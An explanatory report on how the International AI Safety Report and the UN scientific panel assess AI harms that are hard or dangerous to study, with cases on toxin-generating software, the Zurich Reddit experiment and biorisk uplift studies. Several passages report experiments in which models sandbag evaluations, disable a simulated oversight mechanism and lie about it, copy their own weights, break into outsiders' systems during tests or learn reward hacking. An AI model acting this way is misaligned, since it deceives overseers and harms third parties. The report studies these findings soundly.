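# How international AI assessments report harms that are hard or dangerous to study

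## Who assesses AI harms internationally, and where is their evidence thin?

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts from many countries review the published research on a problem, so that governments can debate policy from a shared set of facts. Climate policy has relied on one since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) issued its first report in 1990. Artificial intelligence now has two. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose current edition is by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), grew out of a summit of governments in 2023. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel published its first, provisional assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

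Both deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A common example is a chatbot that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions. Both also face the difficulty that governments want to know about harms on which little research exists, and about a few that researchers cannot study or fully describe without adding to the danger.

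### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. An interim edition came out in May 2024, shortly before a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, before the summit in Paris. The team added two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. The second full edition came out in February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

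Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write the text. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel review a consolidated draft. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the panel's members. For the 2026 edition, the nominating countries included China and India but not the United States, and the companies that reviewed it included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers consider all comments and take them up "where appropriate", so formally no government or company can remove a finding. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

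The authors make no specific policy recommendations. They warn that a risk's place in the report does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that anyone should act on it.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics and kept to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that other bodies, including the UN panel, could address the broader social effects, and that policymakers most need help where the science is thinnest. This matters for anyone who reads the report as a picture of AI harms in general, since its subjects were chosen partly because the evidence on them was poor.

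The analysis also uses only evidence published before December 2025, so a reader in autumn 2026 gets research that is at least ten months old.

Each of the eight sections on risks contains a part headed "Evidence gaps". In shortened form, the eight parts come to this:

| Risk | Main evidence so far | What the authors list as missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Incident databases, surveys, press investigations | How often extortion, sabotage and abuse in schools happen, and how much harm they do |
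| Influence and manipulation | Experiments that measure changes of belief | How manipulation works, and whether the effects hold under realistic conditions |
| Cyberattacks | Benchmarks (standard tests), competitions, companies' threat reports | Reliable tests of capability, and a way to tell whether AI caused an observed rise in attacks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge tests, a few studies on harmless tasks | The effect on actual weapons development, and whether novices or trained people gain more |
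| Reliability | Documented errors, benchmarks | Standard tests for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and data on failures when agents interact |
| Loss of control (AI systems that operate outside anyone's control) | Laboratory demonstrations, theory | Detailed threat models, and grounds for judging whether today's behaviours would carry over to more capable systems |
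| Labour market | Adoption surveys, employment data, experiments on single tasks | Which occupations use AI, which new jobs it creates, what protects workers |
| Human autonomy | Small or short studies, figures from companies | An agreed definition, access to usage data, studies that run for years |

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members had full discretion over the text. They describe it as a broad consensus and expect no member to endorse every point.

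In its press release for the 1 July launch, the United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027, with further assessments and thematic briefs as AI develops. The resolution itself provides for an annual report plus briefs. The panel has named several subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety, and whether governance instruments work.

The United Nations report has a mandate to record scientific consensus and disagreement while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This is hard to do, and the report includes the sentence "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which most readers would take for advice. Bengio and colleagues stay further from giving advice and end their sections with "challenges for policymakers".

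The resolution also confines the panel to "the non-military domain". The panel therefore left out autonomous weapons, and it treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its remit where it concerns the military. Its work would cover a private group that used AI to plan an attack with a toxin, but not an army's weapons programme that did the same.

At the end of the preliminary report the panel gives seven examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

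- Productivity. Savings on single tasks may or may not add up to growth across an economy.
- Jobs. The shape of labour-market effects is unclear, and people early in their careers may be exposed.
- Chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors. AI is lowering the expertise that such work demands, but the panel could not say how large the risk is, or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.
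- Environment and resources. No standard exists for measuring energy, water, emissions, minerals and waste over the whole life of an AI system.
- The supply chain, from mining and chip-making to data labelling and the disposal of hardware.
- Governance instruments. The panel counted more than 40 types and found little evidence on how well they work.
- Individuals and societies. Researchers do not understand how millions of private conversations with AI turn into effects on culture, civic life or social cohesion.

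Both assessments describe jobs, biological and chemical misuse, and effects on people's autonomy as unsettled. The UN list omits loss of control and cyberattacks, although the panel discusses both at length elsewhere in the report. The panel offers the seven subjects on its list only as examples, so a subject's absence doesn't mean the evidence on it is good.

The two assessments are not fully independent, so agreement between them should not count as two separate findings. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-leads the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, senior advisers to the Safety Report, also sit on the panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report when it describes the dilemma that thin evidence creates for policymakers.

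### The terms

The assessments and the research behind them rely on a small set of terms. Some of these, especially "confidence" and "likelihood", have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks | A chatbot that translates, writes code and explains a tax form |
| Evidence gap | A question about a harm that existing research cannot answer with confidence | How often do criminals use cloned voices for extortion? |
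| Evidence dilemma | The choice between acting on AI risks with little evidence and waiting until it may be too late | A ministry must decide on rules for companion chatbots before any long-term study exists |
| Dual-use research | Research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends | Software that predicts toxicity can help chemists avoid poisons or look for them |
| Information hazard | A risk of harm that arises from sharing true information | A paper that explains how to make a virus spread more easily |
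| Capability evaluation | A test of what an AI system can do, usually before release | A developer checks whether a new model can find flaws in software |
| Uplift study | A comparison of how well people do a task with AI help and with a baseline such as internet access alone | Two groups of beginners plan a laboratory procedure, one with a chatbot and one with a search engine |
| Proxy task | A harmless task that needs skills similar to those of a harmful one | Growing a low-risk bacterium in place of a dangerous one |
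| Null result | A study outcome that shows no statistically significant effect, which is not proof that there is none | A trial with 20 people finds no clear difference, but could easily have missed one |
| Expert elicitation | The structured collection of experts' probability judgements | Economists each give their odds that AI will double productivity growth by 2030 |
| Likelihood | The stated probability that an outcome occurs | "There is a 10% chance of this by 2030" |
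| Confidence | How well the evidence and expert agreement support a statement | "Low confidence", because the 10% rests on one small survey |
| Calibrated language | Fixed words for uncertainty, each with a defined probability range or level of support | In IPCC reports "likely" means a probability of at least 66% |

### Why the evidence is missing

Some studies can't be done because they would be too dangerous or illegal. Most gaps in the evidence have more ordinary causes, and the same causes recur across different harms.

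The most obvious reason the evidence is thin is that AI systems change faster than researchers can study them. A careful study takes months to design, run and publish, and by then people are using a newer system. CyberGym, for example, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software. The United Nations panel reports that the success rate on its 1,507 tasks was 22.6% a year before the panel's report. The generation of systems before the current one reached 66.6%, and preview models of 2026 reached 83.1%. The lowest figure was sound, but it would have misled readers within months. The panel gives a similar caution about RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. AI agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell at eight hours. The panel treats those scores as a minimum because newer systems have come out since.

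Assessors also have limited access to data that AI companies hold. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or roughly 490,000 of some 700 million users, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The figure is valuable, but the company holds the conversations behind it, and Bengio and colleagues list limited access to such data among the main obstacles to independent research on how chatbots affect their users. The percentage alone also doesn't show whether chatbots contribute to these crises, since people in distress may simply turn to chatbots more. Researchers cannot solve the access problem by building a comparable system themselves, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments have only somewhat better access. Apart from some disclosures that the law requires,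 their experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

Even with good access, tests would still predict real use poorly, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they describe, researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to sound warm and empathetic. The warm versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to promote conspiracy theories, confirm false beliefs, give unsafe medical advice or make similar errors. They scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem. Other tests overstate what a system can do. Models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts, and if the answers were in their training data, a high score may mostly reflect memory.

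Another difficulty has appeared in the past two years, as some models produce different outputs when the prompt looks like a test. In one experiment, researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model, questions from an evaluation of dangerous capabilities and told it that a high score might lead to the removal of the capability being tested. The model's written reasoning included the guess that this was a test of its alignment (whether its behaviour matches its developers' intentions), and it raised the option of doing badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would restrict their release. Researchers designed these experiments to provoke the behaviour, so the results do not show how often it distorts ordinary pre-release tests. But they make a low score on a dangerous skill, the most reassuring result such a test can give, harder to trust.

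There is often no count of harms to individuals. Individual schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to make sexual images of classmates. The more systematic research that Bengio and colleagues could cite on AI-generated sexual imagery in schools was a study of 17 educators in the United States, who said they were increasingly concerned, and it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. People and companies that fall for AI-enabled fraud keep quiet out of embarrassment. Incident databases show a steep rise since 2021 in events involving AI-generated content, but the rise could come from more abuse or from more attention to it.

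Some effects take years to appear, so a short study can mislead. A 2025 field experiment in Türkiye, described by the United Nations panel, followed nearly a thousand secondary-school students who practised mathematics with and without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but underperformed in a later assessment. Had the researchers stopped after the practice sessions, they would have reported a clear benefit. A second version of the tool, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the later loss. Similarly, in medicine, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after they began working with AI support. Three months is too short to tell whether the skill would keep declining, level off or come back with practice, and most uses of chatbots have not been studied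 for even that long.

Finally, researchers study the people and languages closest to them. The panel notes that economic evidence on AI comes mostly from the United States and Europe, from large firms and formal jobs, and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. Results differ even between rich countries. Studies in the United States found falling relative employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed effects near zero. Gaps in language coverage can lead to physical harm. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", errors that a safety test in English would not have found. The panel adds that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable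 text, which are also the languages the fewest people test.

### From documented harm to theory

These causes do not affect the evidence for every harm equally. Bengio and colleagues say the empirical evidence is now robust in two areas, AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities.

Vulnerabilities are the easier of the two to establish, because other people can check whether a program has a flaw. In a competition run by DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. The United Nations panel could add cases from spring 2026. A model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models.

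Evidence of harm from AI-generated media comes from actual cases and experiments. Executives have transferred millions to fraudsters who used faked voices or faces. In one study, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

However, "robust" applies only to the claims that the harm occurs and that AI can produce it. The same authors report that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often AI-generated media causes harm. They also could not say how far AI had increased the number of cyberattacks, because better detection would also raise the count. A government can therefore learn from this evidence that voice-clone fraud is real, but not how much to spend against it.

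Evidence that AI can manipulate people is substantial in experiments but thin outside them. The experiments are large, and many of them agree. In one, with 76,977 participants, conversations with AI models moved people's stated views on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. But only around 1% of the social media content labelled as misleading is also classed as AI-generated, and when AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments may overstate the effect because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and because people outside an experiment hear competing views. Investigators may also miss the most effective manipulation, since they can't count influence operations that nobody notices.

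The evidence on loss of control comes almost entirely from laboratory work and theory. In one much-cited experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to pursue it "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when questioned, made false statements about what they had done. The experiment shows that models can behave this way when a prompt pushes them to. Experts disagree widely about whether the behaviour would arise unprompted, and in systems capable enough to make it dangerous. On the evidence available at the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. By July 2026, the UN panel was reporting accumulating evidence of AI agents that violate their instructions. Some of the evidence therefore now comes from outside the laboratory, but these violations still fall far short of loss of control.

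Economic forecasts use a different kind of model, and their results depend mostly on the assumptions. The UN panel cites conservative estimates in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. It also cites a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply, and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. Weak effects in current data are consistent with both, because firms usually have to reorganise before a new technology pays off.

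## When can studying or publishing an AI harm cause harm?

Research on some AI harms could itself do damage. A study might produce something dangerous, give attackers useful information, hurt participants, break the law, or interfere with someone else's computers. Most gaps in the evidence on AI harms, however, exist because research is slow, costly or short of data.

These dangers call for different precautions. For example, researchers need legal permission to run a test that would otherwise be a crime, while those whose results would help an attacker can often do the study and publish their work without some details.

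### Legal limits and information hazards

Bengio and colleagues discuss the problem most directly in a short box on why the risk from biological and chemical weapons is hard to assess. The obstacles they name are international treaties, national security law, information hazards and classified data.

Treaties and security laws can keep researchers from starting a study. A researcher who tests whether AI helps people develop a weapon, or who publishes the results, may inadvertently violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention or a national law. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective and peaceful purposes, but it is often hard to know in advance whether a test qualifies. The legal risk is especially high for uplift studies, because their participants attempt the task being studied. Researchers therefore often use proxy tasks instead.

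The same limits affect research on AI-designed toxins. Some software can generate modified versions of known toxins, but the designs may not work. Testing one would require making the toxin, which the law restricts.

Classification causes a different problem, since the evidence may exist but outsiders can't read it. This applies most to governments' use of AI. Evaluators outside government also entirely withhold some results that they consider too sensitive to publish. A reader who finds nothing published on a question therefore can't tell whether anyone has studied it. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how many studies these obstacles have prevented.

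The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined the term "information hazard" and distinguished several forms that hazardous information can take. Three of them matter most here:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb was a useful start for anyone with the right training. A demonstration that something is possible can also encourage others to try it.
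- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. An attacker has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and a prominent warning narrows the search.

Attention hazards are hard to manage through secrecy, because trying to hide something suggests that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

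Bostrom listed ways true information can do harm, without assessing how common or serious they are. He also thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore the hazard, because knowledge has large benefits and ignorance has its own dangers. If a study fits one of his categories, that is therefore a reason to examine it more closely but only a weak reason to suppress it.

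His definition covers only harm caused by information. It leaves out the harm that a deceptive experiment may do to its participants, even if the results are harmless.

### A drug-discovery model turned towards poison

In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that searches for new drugs, to speak about how someone might misuse AI software for drug discovery. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try misusing their own software. They normally used toxicity data to steer it away from dangerous molecules, but this time they had it search for such molecules.

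According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, AI drug discovery software produced 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on an ordinary computer. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some predicted to be more toxic than an established nerve agent.

The result made Urbina and Ekins uncomfortable, and they wondered whether they had already gone too far. They decided not to narrow down the list by computer, and not to make or test any of the items on it. They and their colleagues then published a commentary in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, leaving out the operational details, and briefed the White House's science office.

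The experiment showed that people can redirect software built for medicine towards poisons with very little effort, but not that the new molecules were poisonous. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, makes this distinction and says the danger is how easily the software can be redirected. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the software was searching in the right area, but its figures for the new molecules are still predictions.

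Some experts doubted that the finding had much practical importance. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thought regulation could be premature. Asimov Press's *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* adds that most drug candidates have problems with stability, raw materials or manufacturing, and that a poison would too.

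Making and testing some of the molecules would have answered the sceptics directly, but it would also have created the danger that the researchers were warning about. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought that once they could demonstrate a potential threat, they were obliged to stop. This seems right. Governments needed to know that ordinary research software could be redirected, and hardly anyone had a legitimate need for the list. As a result, however, the case doesn't show how large the risk is.

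Researchers in biology have sometimes avoided the choice by picking a safer subject. One group used an AI model to generate, from scratch, a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria. Bengio and colleagues count this as the first case of AI design at the scale of a whole genome. The group could check that its design worked without making anything that infects people, but the result doesn't show how well the method would work on viruses that do.

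### Publication that helps attackers

The clearest known case of an attention hazard comes from outside AI. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple they were to produce. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on an al-Qaeda computer he had bought in Kabul, and described it in *The Atlantic* in 2004. Public warnings had given al-Qaeda the idea, though not the skill to act on it, and the group is not known to have carried out a biological attack.

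With AI, releasing software may matter more than publishing papers. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Developers cannot recall a tool once others have downloaded it. However, "potential for misuse" is a judgement about what a tool could do, and these figures do not measure actual misuse.

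Biologists have argued for decades about which results to publish. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues apply that experience to AI. They warn that restricting the flow of scientific information involves serious practical and legal difficulties, so they want oversight to focus on the few capabilities that could help start a pandemic and leave most research alone. Only one of the worrying capabilities they listed as examples had been fully realised and scientifically validated when they wrote.

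Pannu and colleagues also advise against relying on lists of dangerous pathogens to decide what to test in AI models. Such lists are easy to follow but can give a false sense of security, because modern biotechnology often transfers single traits from one organism to another. A model could help someone make a harmless microbe dangerous without using any listed organism. They would instead test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a pathogen spread more easily.

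In computer security, publication often protects people, because owners can't repair flaws they don't know about, and the AI tools that find flaws for attackers also find them for defenders. But attackers can adopt an unreliable tool at once, since a failed attempt does them little harm. Organisations in critical sectors need to know that a tool is dependable before they use it, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is no standard way to check this. A finding that is equally useful to both sides in principle may therefore help attackers first.

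### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A team linked to the University of Zurich wanted to know whether AI can also persuade people who don't know they are in an experiment. It chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the team posted AI-written comments without telling the forum's users.

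The team posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Users give a delta to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts had invented identities, including a rape victim, a counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. They also said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments.

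Many people disagreed. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum as a whole, which depends on its users believing they are talking to people.

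According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university's ethics committee described the plan in April 2024 as "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow Reddit's rules. The advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the project, saying it offered important insights at minimal risk. As criticism grew, the researchers apologised and took their preliminary findings offline. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published, as reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It also maintained that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the team was therefore responsible.

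The experiment gives weak evidence that AI can persuade people in an ordinary online debate. A delta records a user's reaction at the time and doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted. The false identities also make the result hard to interpret, because a reader might have been swayed by the supposed experience of an assault survivor rather than by the argument. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a cantonal research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the study's scientific quality was "more than dubious".

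Some of the evidence survived in the AI comments, which had become public. For *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), researchers analysed the persuasive tactics in these comments without any new contact with the forum's users. They point out that the usual consent rules protect individuals, while this experiment also harmed a community. They suggest that future guidelines may need to require consultation with communities and prohibit false identities in places of public debate.

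Other researchers have studied AI persuasion without doing this. All 76,977 participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which the previous section described, gave informed consent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI, but everyone had agreed to be in a study. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) had an AI argue for false claims, but warned participants beforehand that the information might be inaccurate and corrected the claims before people left. OpenAI has tested how persuasive its models are on a downloaded copy of posts from r/ChangeMyView.

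None of these designs shows how people react when they don't know a study is under way, so the gap the Zurich team wanted to fill remains. The moderators say they gladly help researchers who approach them first. A study run with their agreement might have come closer to real conditions than a survey does. The university now says it will coordinate with online communities before experiments of this kind.

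### Tests that are crimes

Developers of image generators need to know whether their models can produce sexual images of children. The most direct test is to ask for one, but if the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to make such an image even with a computer, and the law did not exempt AI developers who wanted to improve safety. They could test whether a model produced legal sexual content or realistic pictures of people, but they had to infer from the results whether it could produce sexual images of children.

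The UK has changed its law to permit testing by organisations that the government authorises. This should let testers find weak safeguards in time for developers to fix them before a model's release. Testing still has drawbacks, since staff may have to look at the images a model produces and the organisation has to keep them from leaking. Testing also shows only what a model can produce, so a government that wants to know how often pupils make sexual images of their classmates would still need surveys and police data.

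The change applies only in the UK. Elsewhere, a company has to check whether local law allows the same test, and a cautious legal department may well decide against running it. Published results on this harm may therefore depend as much on where a developer works as on how dangerous its model is.

### Tests that reach real systems

A test of whether an AI agent can break into computers needs a believable target. Bengio and colleagues write that the damage an agent could do depends partly on how critical the connected systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. Severely limiting all three makes a test safe, but testers then learn little about how the agent would act in a company's network. They learn more from a more realistic setting, but mistakes there are more serious.

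Researchers often use stand-ins to avoid causing the harm being studied. In one laboratory study, a model was told that certain files were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to new servers. This showed that the model would try to copy itself when it had the opportunity, but no real model escaped.

Stand-ins only help if the test stays inside its boundaries. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, all disclosed testing incidents, including some in which AI agents got into outsiders' real systems. An organisation whose system is breached this way has to investigate the intrusion and repair any damage, whatever the testers intended. Like the users of r/ChangeMyView, it never agreed to take part.

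The incidents did produce evidence that was hard to get in other ways. The objection that researchers provoked the behaviour is weaker when an agent does something that its testers neither planned nor wanted. But nobody can responsibly repeat an accidental intrusion to measure how often it happens, and the public knows only about the cases that testers noticed and chose to disclose.

### Models that train on accounts of misbehaviour

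Bostrom was mainly concerned with human readers, but AI developers train their models on text from the internet, including research papers and news stories about AI. Some researchers worry that accounts of AI systems lying or cheating could teach later models to do the same.

Two sets of experiments suggest that the effect is real. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on invented documents that discussed but did not demonstrate reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored). Models trained on documents that presented reward hacking as typical of Anthropic's AI became more likely to do it, although further training of the kind developers use before release removed the most serious cases.

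In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on differing amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding documents about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, while adding documents about good behaviour cut the rate of bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

Both teams used concentrated doses of artificial text and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their results do not show that a single published paper noticeably changes the next chatbot. The results are still a reason for developers to monitor their training data. Developers can filter out transcripts of misbehaviour or add better examples. This seems preferable to keeping the misbehaviour secret, which would also keep the evidence from regulators and other researchers.

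### Three questions about a claimed hazard

When someone argues that a finding is too dangerous to publish, it helps to ask whether the information is new, whether anyone could use it, and whether it would help attackers more than defenders.

The first question is what publication would add to the information already available. Pannu and colleagues similarly ask how much an AI model adds to the risk from existing technology such as search engines. Withholding details that anyone could find with a short search achieves little. But old information can still create an attention hazard, so it also matters how prominently a publication would display it.

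Whether information is usable depends on who reads it. Someone without a laboratory can do little with a general warning about toxic molecules, while a specialist might need only a hint. It is still unsettled whether AI helps novices or specialists more, so it will often be uncertain whether a piece of information is usable.

Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends largely on how fast each can act. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer. This is a good reason to be more careful with biological details than with most software flaws.

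Applied to some of the cases above, the questions give these answers:

| Information | Is it new? | Is it usable? | Who gains more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery software can be redirected towards poisons | It was to many policymakers in 2022 | Only with the software and considerable skill | Probably defenders, who can plan oversight |
| The list of molecules that the software produced | Mostly | Possibly, by a trained chemist with a laboratory | Attackers |
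| A software flaw that nobody has repaired | Yes | Often at once | Attackers, until a repair is available |
| AI comments can change opinions on a forum | Partly | Hardly, since anyone with a chatbot can already try | Forums and regulators |

The first two rows come from the same study but have opposite answers, so the questions work best when asked about particular details. A researcher who finds one dangerous passage can remove it and publish the rest.

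Bostrom notes that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz as saying that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders. An AI company has a similar temptation to keep a bad safety test result secret, because the result may be embarrassing as well as sensitive. If the company calls the result hazardous, it should be able to say which details an attacker could use, and publish the fact that the model failed.

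## How can a danger be measured without creating it?

Nobody can responsibly find out whether AI helps people make a biological weapon by asking them to make one. Researchers measure something safer and reason from it to the danger. The reasoning usually has five steps, each closer to a real attack than the one before:

1. A knowledge benchmark tests whether a model can answer questions about biology.
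2. A troubleshooting test checks whether the model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed.
3. A proxy task stands in for the dangerous work.
4. An uplift study measures how much AI helps people with such a task.
5. A risk estimate states how much likelier an attack has become.

To get from any step to the next, researchers have to assume something that they haven't measured.

### Tests of the model alone

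Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to repeat because a developer can run the same questions on every new model. Bengio and colleagues report that the best models now approach or exceed experts' scores on a range of tests related to biological and chemical weapons.

Those scores point to danger only if a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back, and it may not be. Much of the knowledge is already on the internet, and a person who can describe a procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

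When models did worse than experts on biology tests, companies could cite the results as a reason to think the risk was small. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that this argument no longer works, because models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. The high scores don't prove that the models are dangerous, so they are less useful than the low scores were.

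Troubleshooting tests come closer to laboratory work. When an experiment fails, an experienced scientist often knows why from practice rather than from reading. This know-how, which is hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge. The best-known test of it is the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on test questions in the experts' own specialties. The figure is a ranking against people, not the share of questions o3 answered correctly.

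This step assumes that a user could get the same answers from the model and act on them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts write many benchmark questions in technical language, yet people often take the scores to show how much AI would help a novice. A novice may leave out an important detail, fail to recognise a wrong answer, or not know what to ask next.

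One way to check is to include people in the test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices missed some of what the models could offer, even on tasks that required no lab work.

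### Plans on paper

Researchers who use a proxy task have to assume that it is hard in the same way as the dangerous one. A proxy can be too easy, for instance if the researchers supply all the equipment. It can also be too hard, since volunteers on a fixed schedule can't spend two years on it or get help from a friend with the right training.

The simplest proxy is a written plan, which experts then grade. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four early studies of this kind. A small group of students took part in the first. RAND, a research organisation, ran the second, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran the other two.

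| Study | Participants | Internet-only comparison? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise, 2023 | 9 to 12 students without scientific training | No | The researchers expected AI to make pandemic agents widely accessible |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varying experience of biology and AI | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
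| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", of unclear statistical significance |

The student exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the students would have done just as well with a search engine. RAND and OpenAI ran studies with comparison groups and got null results. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack.

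That is a stronger conclusion than the studies support. In OpenAI's study, the experts who had AI scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those who didn't, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a study of this size can easily miss a real difference. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and point out that one company, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies with a comparison group, so a flaw in its methods could have affected all three results.

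A 2025 trial had a different result. For the system card (the safety documentation) of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested people on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had AI models without the relevant safeguards, and others had only the internet. Bengio and colleagues write that the models gave substantial assistance, but that larger studies need to confirm such findings. Claude Opus 4 was much more capable than the models in the earlier studies, which may explain the different result. But the tasks also differed, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the model.

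Treating a better plan as a greater danger assumes that its author could carry it out. A grader can spot a missing step in a plan, but the document doesn't show whether its author would contaminate the first sample.

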